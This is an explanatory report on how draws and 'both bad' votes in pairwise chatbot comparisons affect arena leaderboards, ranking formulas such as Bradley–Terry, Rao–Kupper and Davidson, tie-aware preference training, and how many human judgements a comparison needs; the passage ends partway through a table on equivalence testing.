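Arena users can declare a draw instead of picking a winner. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, which cover text chat (106,000 votes on 55 models), search tools (24,000 votes on 13) and models that can interpret images (30,000 votes on 17).

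Tang and colleagues found that draws were about equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart, and only slightly rarer among the most unequal tenth of pairings. This suggests that a tie does not mean the models are equally capable. The prompt mattered more than the gap in ratings. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated the prompts of 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Prompts rated 0 for difficulty were 37 percent more likely than others to end in a draw, and those rated 0 for subjectivity were 35 percent more likely. The most subjective prompts produced a winner more often, perhaps because people have stronger feelings about creative writing.

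This fits the Canberra example, where the models gave the same answer because there was only one correct answer. However, the effect appears mainly at the ends of the scales, and it depends on a model's difficulty ratings. Organisers who want fewer ties may do better to use harder prompts than to remove the tie button.

Tie rates also vary with the setting. Petrova and colleagues' paid participants declared far fewer ties in their overall verdicts than arena users do, perhaps because their longer conversations gave them more to judge.

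Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues separated the two kinds of tie. They analysed 5,103 votes from an arena for AI search tools, all on conversations with a single prompt and reply. Users had the usual four answers and chose "tie" in 20.5 percent of cases and "both bad" in 11.4 percent. The remaining votes were split about equally between the two models. Merging "tie" and "both bad" would have hidden about 580 reports that both models had failed, which were more than a third of the votes without a winner.

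The same study had GPT-4.1 judge these pairs. The model declared a tie in only 4.25 percent of them, while users did so in 31.9 percent. The instructions may explain part of the gap. They told the model to choose the better answer and recommended a tie only if the two replies cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information. The model also had no "both bad" option for pairs in which both replies were useless.

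Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of a method that declares ties more freely. The method breaks the replies down into individual facts, called nuggets, scores each reply by how many of the relevant facts it contains, and treats a very small difference in score as a tie. In the pairs where the user had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one 66 percent of the time and the nugget method 54 percent. GPT-4.1 also picked the opposite winner more often, in 1,102 pairs against 817. It did both more often because it declared fewer ties. When it named a winner, it was no more accurate, agreeing with the user in about 68 percent of those pairs, compared with about 70 percent for the nugget method.

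### Forced choice and the selection of an automated judge

Many organisations use a language model as a judge because it is cheaper than a person. They usually choose the judge whose ratings agree best with human ratings, so a flaw in how they collected the human ratings can lead them to the wrong judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how forced choice, which requires raters to pick a single answer, affects this selection. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. For example, a comment can be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, but under forced choice the rater can give only one of these answers.

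*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes letting raters select every answer that could reasonably apply, instead of forcing them to choose one. An earlier version of the paper tested eight commercial models as judges under both sets of instructions. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the human forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the standard was every reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove were 30 percent less consistent with the human ones. The final version covers nine models and reports that forced choice can lead to a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse.

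These results are limited because the researchers had people's real forced choices but no data on which other answers the same people would have accepted. They assumed that some share of those who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and tried a range of values for that share. The study therefore shows that forced choice can select the wrong judge under plausible assumptions. How often this happens in practice depends on which other answers people would actually accept.

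Raters did not compare the outputs of two models in any of the 11 tasks. In seven, they judged the quality of a single text, such as whether a comment was toxic, a summary was fluent or a reply was easy to understand. In two, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In another, they judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Only the remaining task offered a choice between two alternatives, both possible explanations of how the beginning of a story led to its ending.

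The mathematical part of the study does apply to comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how many raters found more than one answer reasonable, unless the instructions provide a separate answer for that case. Suppose 100 raters must choose between outputs A and B, and 60 choose B. Perhaps 60 firmly prefer B and 40 firmly prefer A, or perhaps 20 firmly prefer B and the other 80 have no preference and split evenly. Both cases produce the same votes, so collecting more forced choices won't help distinguish them. For comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option. If the forced choices already exist, they suggest collecting answers both with and without that option for a small sample and using it to correct the rest.

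### Which format for which purpose

It is usually best to let raters declare ties. An analyst who wants only decisive judgements can drop the ties later, and one who is building a ranking can count each as half a win. If raters are forced to choose, the analyst cannot tell afterwards which choices were guesses.

One clearly defined tie option is enough for a ranking, since two equally good replies and two equally bad ones reveal equally little about which model is stronger. A "both bad" button is still useful for finding prompts on which every model fails. The organiser should keep the same buttons for as long as the ranking runs, since a new one may change the tie rate. If the models are very close and slight preferences matter, the organiser can follow a tie with a second question, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" This takes the rater one more click and records slight preferences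 separately from firm ones.

Judgements used as training data should be more detailed. A graded scale with a midpoint lets the developer give more weight to "much better" than to "slightly better" and leave out pairs that were "about the same". Raters should also be able to report that both outputs are bad. Otherwise the vegan recipe with butter may enter the training data as a preferred answer because the other recipe was worse. Raters should be allowed to skip pairs too, because if they guess about the two medicines, they have an even chance of rewarding the wrong reply.

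When ratings will inform a release decision, the organiser needs to know how often both models fail. Suppose a firm tests a new chatbot against its old one on 200 customer questions. The new one wins 70, the old one wins 50, and 80 have no winner. If raters have only a single tie button, this looks like a modest improvement. But if they can answer "both bad" and do so for 60 of the 80, the new chatbot fails on at least 30 percent of the questions, and the firm should probably not release it. Asking raters whether each reply is acceptable and then which they prefer is better still, because a winning reply can also be unacceptable.

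Sometimes the firm only needs to know that a new, cheaper model is no worse than the old one. Many ties are then encouraging, though they could also mean that raters missed a difference. The firm should also plan for a bigger test. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* reports that showing two products are similar takes twice as many assessors as showing they differ, at the same level of statistical accuracy.

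## Turning votes and ties into scores

To rank models, an organiser has to turn votes into one score per model, and the treatment of ties can change the result considerably. Suppose raters compare models A and B on 100 prompts. A wins 40 times, B wins 25 times, and 35 votes are ties. On the rating scale that arenas use, A's lead can be 53, 60 or 82 points, depending only on how the analyst treats the ties.

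### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same prediction, because only the ratio matters, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by giving one model a strength of 1.

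With two models and no ties, the ratio of wins is the best estimate of the ratio of strengths. With more models, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This allows comparisons between models that were never paired. If A beats B in two comparisons out of three, and B beats C equally often, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both results and predict that A will beat C in four out of five. The method also accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

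This assumes that the models can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. If C beats A, perhaps because C is good at the tasks that A is bad at, no set of strengths can fit all three results.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths into ratings on the scale that the Elo system made familiar in chess. A's rating minus B's is

D = 400 × log₁₀(a / b),

so a model ten times as strong as another is 400 points ahead. To get back from a gap to a probability, the formula is

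P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time. This rises to 76 percent for a 200-point lead and 91 percent for a 400-point lead. A seven-point lead corresponds to only 51 percent, and that figure does not account for sampling error.

The number 400 and the starting level of the scale are both conventions. Arena multiplies its estimates by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of chess ratings, a change it describes as "purely cosmetic". The correct multiplier depends on which logarithm the software uses. Many statistics packages report natural logarithms, which have to be multiplied by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). Multiplying them by 400 would more than double every gap between scores.

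### Four ways to treat a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so an analyst with ties must change either the votes or the formula.

One way to handle a tie is to give each model half a win. A then has 57.5 wins out of 100 and B has 42.5, which gives a strength ratio of 1.35 and a gap of about 53 points.

Another method is to drop the ties and keep only the 65 decisive judgements. A wins 61.5 percent of these, so the strength ratio is 40/25, or 1.6, and the gap is about 82 points. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard from a German research institute, leaves ties out of its head-to-head win rates. It labels the figures "ties excluded" and gives the number of decisive votes behind each. Such labels are useful because A's "win rate" in the example could be 40, 57.5 or 61.5 percent, depending on how ties are counted.

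The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper changed the formula in 1967. They assumed that a rater perceives some difference between the two items each time, and that this perceived difference varies around the true one. If it is too small to notice, the rater declares a tie. In the notation of *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010), the three probabilities are

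P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (θa + b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(θa + b)].

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths, as before, and θ (theta) sets the threshold. When θ is 1, its lowest value, ties disappear and the formula becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry.

In the example, A won 40 times and failed to win 60 times, so a/(θb) = 40/60. B won 25 times and failed to win 75 times, so b/(θa) = 25/75. Dividing the first equation by the second gives (a/b)² = 2, so the strength ratio is 1.41 and the gap is about 60 Elo points. Multiplying the two equations gives θ² = 4.5, so θ is 2.12. This threshold is about 131 Elo points, which is how much better a reply must seem before the rater will choose it.

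*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a tie as the middle of three ordered answers, with a cutoff on either side. If the two cutoffs are equally far from zero, this is the Rao–Kupper model. Unequal cutoffs could also capture a tendency to favour one side of the screen.

In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed a different formula, which gives ties a weight of their own:

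P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

The tie parameter ν (nu) is zero or more, and a higher value means more ties. The term √(ab) is the geometric mean of the two strengths. All three probabilities have the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second gives a/b = 40/25 = 1.6. The gap is again about 82 points, as if the analyst had dropped the ties. The ties determine only ν, which is 35/√(40 × 25), or 1.11.

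| Treatment | Strength ratio | Gap in points | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 1.35 | 53 | – |
| Ties dropped | 1.60 | 82 | – |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.41 | 60 | θ = 2.12 |
| Davidson | 1.60 | 82 | ν = 1.11 |

### Why the results differ

Counting ties as half-wins produces the smallest gap because it treats every tie as evidence that the models are equal. If the prompts had been easier, the raters might have cast 16 votes for A, 10 for B and 74 for a tie. A's lead would then shrink to about 21 points with half-wins but stay at 82 with ties dropped, since 16 to 10 is the same ratio as 40 to 25. The half-win figure is an average over all the prompts, including those on which both models did equally well, while the figure without ties covers only the prompts on which a rater saw a difference.

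Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's both reproduce the 40, 25 and 35 votes exactly, so these votes can't show which formula is right. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains how their definitions of strength differ using the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the ratio of two items' chances of winning must equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson's formula follows the axiom, so 40 wins to 25 means a strength ratio of 1.6. Rao and Kupper's formula departs from it because its threshold turns a larger share of the weaker model's wins into ties, so a strength ratio of 1.41 produces a ratio of 1.6 among the decisive votes. A gap of 60 points under Rao and Kupper's method can therefore describe the same voting as a gap of 82 under Davidson's, and ratings from different methods are not comparable.

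With only two models, the choice of method affects the size of the lead but not who leads. With three or more it can change the order. Suppose models D and E each meet model F 100 times:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score with half-wins | Score without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D against F | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| E against F | 65 | 30 | 5 | 67.5% | 68.4% |

D ranks first if the analyst drops the ties, but E ranks first if each tie counts as half a win. Rao–Kupper and Davidson also rank E first if they use a single tie parameter for all 200 votes. Davidson's model agreed with dropping ties in the two-model example, but that agreement doesn't carry over to a leaderboard. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a points system with two points for a win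 and one for a tie, provided that all pairs meet equally often.

Both orders are valid. D rarely loses to F, perhaps because it is a newer version of the same model and usually gives a similar answer. E beats F more often than D does, but also loses to it three times as often. Someone who wants to replace F with as few complaints as possible might choose D, while someone who wants visible improvements might choose E.

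Researchers still use more than one method. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks models using both Bradley–Terry with half-wins and the Davidson model. An organiser can do the same with little extra work, and either way should publish the wins, losses and ties for each pair of models so that others can repeat the calculation.

### Whether draws help to predict votes

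Half-wins, Rao–Kupper and Davidson all assume that a tie is evidence about the two models' relative strength. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on their three arena datasets with four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2 (a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is), TrueSkill and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote.

Elo shows most simply how a draw normally enters such a system. After each vote, a model's rating changes according to the rule

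new rating = old rating + K × (y − E).

Here y is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss), E is the result the current ratings predicted, and K sets the step size. A draw between models with different ratings moves those ratings closer together. For example, if a model rated 1,600 draws with one rated 1,400, E for the favourite is 0.76. With K at 10, the favourite loses 2.6 points and its opponent gains 2.6.

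Tang and colleagues went through the votes in chronological order and used the current ratings to predict each result as a win, a loss or a draw. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted draws as well as wins and losses. If draws contained useful information about strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

Leaving ties out of the rating updates slightly improved the predictions. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy rose by 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for Bradley–Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. Of 23 comparisons, 18 were statistically significant. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer updates. Predictions of ties also improved.

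The researchers set up the test in a way that favoured the usual practice of updating ratings after draws. Each system predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. The researchers tuned that threshold on the first 5 percent of the data with draw updates switched on, then used the same threshold for the version without them.

These percentages are relative, and the absolute gains are tiny. On the search data, ignoring draws raised Bradley–Terry's accuracy from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. On the image data, the gain was half that. The choice of rating system mattered more, since Elo trailed the other three by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

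Tang and colleagues attribute draws mainly to the prompt, because very easy and highly objective prompts produced more of them. The gap between the models' ratings had much less effect. In the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps, draws were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as elsewhere.

This last result also fits poorly with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which both predict fewer ties the further one AI model is ahead of the other. With the parameters from the worked example, both predict ties in about 36 percent of comparisons between equal AI models. If one AI model won nine out of ten decisive votes, Rao–Kupper would predict ties in about 20 percent of comparisons and Davidson in about 25 percent. The tie rate fell much less in the arena data, though few of the real pairings may have been so lopsided.

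But Tang and colleagues tried neither model, so their study doesn't show that a leaderboard using one of them would do better without ties. Of the four systems they tested, TrueSkill is the most similar because it has a built-in margin for draws, and it gained least from ignoring them. This may mean that a system that handles draws sensibly loses little by keeping them. The evidence is weak, though, because Glicko-2 has no such margin and gained almost as little.

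The explanation based on prompts has weaknesses too. GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings may not reflect how hard the prompts are for other models or for people. The study also puts all votes without a winner into one category, which could hide part of the effect of difficulty. Very easy prompts should produce ties because both models succeed, while very hard ones should produce "both bad" votes because both fail.

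A tie may not mean that two models are equally strong, but the study gives little reason to expect that ignoring ties would make a leaderboard much better. If leaving them out changes the ranking, the organiser should report this.

### What a leaderboard loses by merging "both bad" with ties

Early arena code scored "tie" and "both bad" votes the same way. Users in a forum thread started by ehalit, *Human level representation?*, quoted a version that gave each model half a point for either vote. One of them wondered why the site had two buttons that did the same thing.

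Counting ties between good answers and ties between bad answers as the same result does little harm to a ranking, but it hides whether the models are any good. If two models tie on every prompt, they get the same ratings whether both always answer perfectly or both always fail.

Merging the answers can also distort the gaps between ratings over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, replacing decisive votes rather than ordinary ties. The share rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

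The most likely reason voters rejected both replies more often is that they came to expect more of AI. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voter, or at least the same network address, over time, and it remained when they allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Yet when voters did choose a winner, the share preferring the stronger model showed no trend in 2024.

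In the worked example, a trend like this would move about 13 of the 65 decisive votes to "both bad" in eight months, leaving 32 votes for A, 20 for B and 48 without a winner. If votes without a winner were counted as half-wins, A's lead would fall from 53 to 42 points, although neither model had changed and voters still preferred A by the same ratio. If the analyst dropped those votes, the lead would stay at 82. This is a reason to drop them, at least as a check, when comparing gaps from different years.

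Some analysts score ties and "both bad" votes differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of an Arena dataset for research, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Suppose the 35 votes in the example are 20 ties and 15 "both bad". A then gets 50 points and B gets 35, because neither gains points from the "both bad" votes. The points no longer add up to 100, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't represent a comparison that both sides lose.

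Frick, Chen and colleagues, several of whom ran Chatbot Arena, found a way round this. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), they add an imaginary "bad" model with a strength of 1 and extend the Rao–Kupper formula:

P(A wins) = a / (a + λb + 1)

P(B wins) = b / (b + λa + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b).

The parameter λ (lambda) has the same role as θ, and the remaining probability goes to ordinary ties. Strong models are now unlikely to get a "both bad" vote, so strengths have an absolute meaning as well as a relative one.

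With 40 votes for A, 25 for B, 20 ties and 15 "both bad", A's strength is about 3.4 and B's is about 2.3. With 5 ties and 30 "both bad" votes instead, they fall to about 1.4 and 0.9. A leads B in both cases, but in the second B is weaker than the imaginary bad model. Counting each tie or "both bad" vote as half a win for each model would give identical ratings for the two sets of votes.

Frick and colleagues also let the strengths and λ vary with the prompt. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and estimate these numbers for it. An easy question can thus have a high chance of a tie without making the models look equally strong in general. Tang and colleagues later made a similar recommendation, to take the properties of prompts into account. The method requires far more data and computing than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, and a prediction for one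 prompt is harder for outsiders to check than a count of votes.

### How Arena scores ties in 2026

Arena still appears to count both kinds of tie as half a win, a fairly safe inference from its published method and the lack of any recorded change. Tang and colleagues describe its earlier method as recording a draw as both a win and a loss, which is equivalent. Arena still uses Bradley–Terry, and the leaderboard code that LMArena published contains that model and an extension for features such as style, but no separate model for ties. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every change of method since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change to the scoring of ties up to October 26, 2026.

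Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and since May 12 it has counted the votes from these battles in its leaderboards. Users can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so the votes it keeps from these chats include no ties.

The leaderboard therefore combines votes that include ties with votes that don't. Suppose the 100 votes in the worked example came from ordinary battles, and 65 more came from converted chats and also split 40 to 25. With ties counted as half-wins, A's lead would rise from 53 to about 64 points, even though raters' preference for A hadn't changed. Arena corrects the votes from converted chats for two biases, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat, but neither correction accounts for the missing ties.

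The real effect may be smaller or larger than in this example. Converted chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, on which people may tie less often anyway. Even so, the mix of votes changed in May 2026, which matters when comparing the gaps on Arena's leaderboard before and after that date.

### Training on ties

Ties cause a similar problem in training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, makes the preferred reply more likely and the other one less likely. If one of two equally good replies is labelled the winner, DPO still trains the chatbot to favour it. Developers can avoid this by discarding ties, but then the chatbot learns nothing from them.

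*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with one based on Rao–Kupper. When one reply wins, training works much as before, except that the winner's estimated reward has to exceed the loser's by a margin. When the replies tie, training moves their estimated rewards closer together and changes nothing if they are already equal.

The researchers tested this on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, using 20,000 pairs, of which 0 to 30 percent were ties. Their method generally did better than DPO, but adding ties didn't always help. On MT Bench, a test of conversation, Mistral scored 6.74 without ties and 6.24 with 30 percent ties. Llama did best with 20 percent. The method had an advantage over DPO even when the training data had no ties, so some of that advantage must come from the margin.

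Most of these ties were pairs to which GPT-4 had given equal scores, so they were not human judgements either. In a smaller test with human votes from Chatbot Arena, adding 17 percent ties raised the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' version of Mistral at predicting preferences from 76.8 to 78.5 percent, while DPO's fell from 77.5 to 76.3 percent. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation of its experiments and describes such data as expensive to collect.

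The kind of tie the rater meant also matters for training, because a method that only moves two replies' rewards closer together can't teach a chatbot to avoid both. If the raters rejected both vegan recipes and the developer records a tie, the chatbot will learn that butter and ground almonds are equally acceptable.

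## How many judgements are enough

In the previous section's example, model A won 40 of 65 decisive judgements. This lead could be due to chance, since two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven about 8 percent of the time. How many more judgements the organiser needs depends mainly on how close the models are.

### The preference margin and the sample-size rule

The preference margin is the distance between the share of decisive judgements a model wins and one half. A model that wins 56 percent of them has a margin of 0.06. Lee (2026) uses the margin in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* to estimate how many judgements a comparison needs.

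The estimate depends on how much a share of votes varies by chance. With n independent judgements and two fairly close models, the observed share has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true share) of 1/(2√n). The result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the two models are equal, 5 percent of studies will still wrongly identify a winner.

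The organiser also wants the test to find a real difference. For it to succeed in 90 percent of studies, known as 90 percent power, the true share must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold. The margin δ (delta) therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

δ = 3.24 / (2√n), so n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

For a share of 56 percent, this gives 2.63/0.06², or about 731 decisive judgements. If 35 percent of votes are ties, the organiser has to collect 731/0.65, or about 1,125 votes.

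| True share of decisive judgements | Margin | Decisive judgements needed | Votes needed if 35% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 | 40,500 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 10,100 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 1,618 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 1,125 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 405 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 102 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. A seven-point lead on an arena leaderboard corresponds to a share of about 51 percent, so confirming it by direct comparison would take about 26,000 decisive judgements between the two models. An organiser who accepts 80 percent power can replace the constant 2.63 with 1.96, which reduces the number of judgements needed for a 56 percent share from 731 to 545.

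The organiser must fix the number of judgements in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5 percent level will declare false winners more than 5 percent of the time.

### Why a small pilot is a poor guide

Nobody knows the true margin before the study, so Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In Lee's example, a model wins 28 of 50 (56 percent), which leads to the figure of 731. But two equal models would produce a split at least that uneven in 48 percent of pilots of that size.

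A confidence interval shows how little the pilot has settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when a share is close to 0 or 1:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 28 wins out of 50, the interval runs from 42 to 69 percent. If the true share is 69 percent, about 74 decisive judgements are enough. If it is 50 percent, neither model is better, so no number of judgements is enough, and if it is 42 percent, the other model is better. If the organiser trusts the pilot and collects 731 judgements but the true share is 53 percent, the study has only a 37 percent chance of detecting the difference.

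It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would affect a decision. If a firm would switch chatbots only if the new one won at least 55 percent of decisive judgements, it should plan to collect 1,052 of them, whatever the pilot shows. The pilot is still useful for estimating the tie rate, finding faulty instructions and spotting a difference so large that a small study is enough.

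Existing leaderboard scores can replace a pilot, but they are less reliable for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The scores of two versions of the Yi-Large model implied that the better one would win 55 percent of decisive judgements between them, but it won 65 percent of the 229 in the data. A planner using the scores would have asked for 1,052 judgements when about 117 might have been enough.

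Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were more lopsided than Bradley–Terry predicted, probably because similar replies differ in only a few details, which raters can concentrate on. The effect was smaller when they counted ties as half-wins. Versions of one model also tied more often, in 44 percent of votes compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. A developer testing an update may therefore need fewer decisive judgements than the leaderboard implies, but more of the votes will be ties.

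### How often models are nearly tied

Lee calls a pair of models nearly tied if the margin is at most 0.10, meaning that each wins between 40 and 60 percent of the decisive judgements. Of the 34 pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive judgements, six (17.6 percent) were nearly tied. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires about 500 decisive judgements to detect.

The other pairs were mostly easy to separate. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.321, for which 26 judgements are enough, but the paper's summary describes most comparisons as having small margins. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner attracted more votes and so were more likely to enter the sample. In any case, a developer comparing a new model with its predecessor should expect a smaller margin than the typical arena pair has.

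Lee also reports near-ties in 14.2 percent of 5,016 comparisons of AI-generated images, and in 41 percent of the model pairs in BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before they vote. The figure for chat is 17.6 percent, and Lee concludes that code is hard to judge even with the program running. But the 41 percent is weak evidence that code comparisons are closer than chat comparisons, because code pairs needed only ten decisive votes to be included. With ten votes, a pair with a true 70–30 split will look nearly tied about a third of the time, and an exactly equal pair will look clearly separated just as often. Lee also reports 66 code pairs among ten models, although ten models can form only 45.

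### Whether curated prompts help

Lee argues that curated prompts produce larger margins than the prompts people bring to an arena, so a study that uses them needs fewer judgements. The evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions on which experts compared six models. Yet Lee's own figures show larger margins in the arena:

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model pairs | 34 | 15 |
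| Margin, 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Margin, 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| 95% interval for the median | 0.216–0.371 | 0.181–0.403 |
| Nearly tied pairs | 17.6% | 20.0% |

The intervals overlap so much that the table doesn't show the opposite of Lee's claim either. The two sets also contain different pairs of models, and that difference could easily outweigh any effect of the prompts.

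Two other results in the paper do favour MT-Bench. In equal samples of 50 votes, differences were easier to detect in MT-Bench, though this test seems, from the number of samples, to have included many more arena pairs than the 34 in the table. For model pairs in both datasets, Lee also found that verdicts varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the arena as in MT-Bench. But almost every arena prompt had only one vote per pair, so the variation could come from the voters as easily as from the prompts. Curated prompts may well make differences easier to detect, but these results don't justify planning a smaller study.

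### Which prompts should get the votes

Lee proves that an organiser can't save many votes by concentrating on certain prompts when the difference between two models is spread evenly over all types of prompt. In that case the best plan, to within a constant factor, is to sample each type in proportion to how common it is.

If the difference is concentrated in a few types of prompt, a two-stage plan can do better. The organiser collects a few judgements on every type, then spends the rest of the budget on the types with the largest margins. Lee tested this by replaying existing votes. On MT-Bench, the plan raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, with most of the gain in a few pairs. On Chatbot Arena, it did not improve the average and sometimes did worse, because the first stage used up votes without finding useful prompts.

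An older approach selects prompts before anyone votes. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that two models had assigned to the words of their own replies, and gave raters the prompts with the biggest differences first. The best result was for two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, where the first fifth of the prompts produced 54 percent fewer ties than in a random order. With the same measure, ties fell by 22 percent for two sizes of another model, Dolly, and rose by 1.4 percent when Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly. All the models were small by today's standards, and the method needs word probabilities that companies don't always release.

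Selecting prompts this way also changes what the votes measure. Suppose users send 800 factual questions and 200 coding tasks. On the factual questions, raters prefer A 60 times and B 100 times, and call the other 640 pairs ties. On the coding tasks, they prefer A 96 times and B 64 times, and call 40 pairs ties. Judging only the coding tasks cuts the tie rate from 68 to 20 percent and gives A 60 percent of the decisive judgements, but B leads by 164 to 156 over all the prompts.

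Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can over-represent some kinds of prompt, and they intend it for deciding what to judge first rather than what to leave out. An organiser who can't get every prompt judged should keep a random sample of prompts for the overall result, or record how likely each prompt was to be chosen and weight the votes to correct for it.

### What ties do to the budget

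Lee's appendix suggests that ties are more common in close comparisons. The median tie rate was 21.1 percent in closely matched arena pairs, compared with 11.4 percent in all well-sampled pairs. Tang and colleagues found a much weaker link between closeness and ties in larger datasets, so it is best to estimate the tie rate from a pilot on the models being compared.

Lee also finds that counting ties as half-wins shrinks the margins and raises the number of judgements needed. At the 10th percentile, the margin fell from 0.133 with ties dropped to 0.105 with half-wins. (The paper's main results give 0.082 for the first of these figures, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

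Some of the extra requirement comes from using the rule where it doesn't apply. If A wins 56 percent of decisive judgements and 35 percent of votes are ties, its score with half-wins is 53.9 percent, a margin of 0.039. With that margin, the rule gives about 1,730 votes instead of 1,125. But the rule only holds when every vote counts as 0 or 1, and scores vary less when many votes count as one half. Correcting for this brings the number back to about 1,125. Ties increase the number of votes a study needs, but for two models it makes little difference to the test whether the analyst drops them or counts them as half-wins.

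### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study was too small to find one. Suppose a firm compares its chatbot with a cheaper one, and the current chatbot wins 51 percent of 200 decisive judgements. The difference isn't significant, but the firm can't conclude that the two are equally good, because a study of this size would miss a true win rate of 55 percent about 71 percent of the time. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature.

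No study can prove that two models are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. The organiser first decides which differences are negligible, for example any share between 45 and 55 percent. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true share is 45 percent or less and one against the possibility that it is 55 percent or more. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the models are equivalent for the organiser's purpose. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55. (The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error on one side.)

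Combining this with the ordinary test for a difference gives four possible results:

| Decisive judgements | A's share | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51% | 45.2–56.8% | Unresolved |
| 1,000 | 51% | 48.4–53.6% | No difference found, and any difference is negligible |
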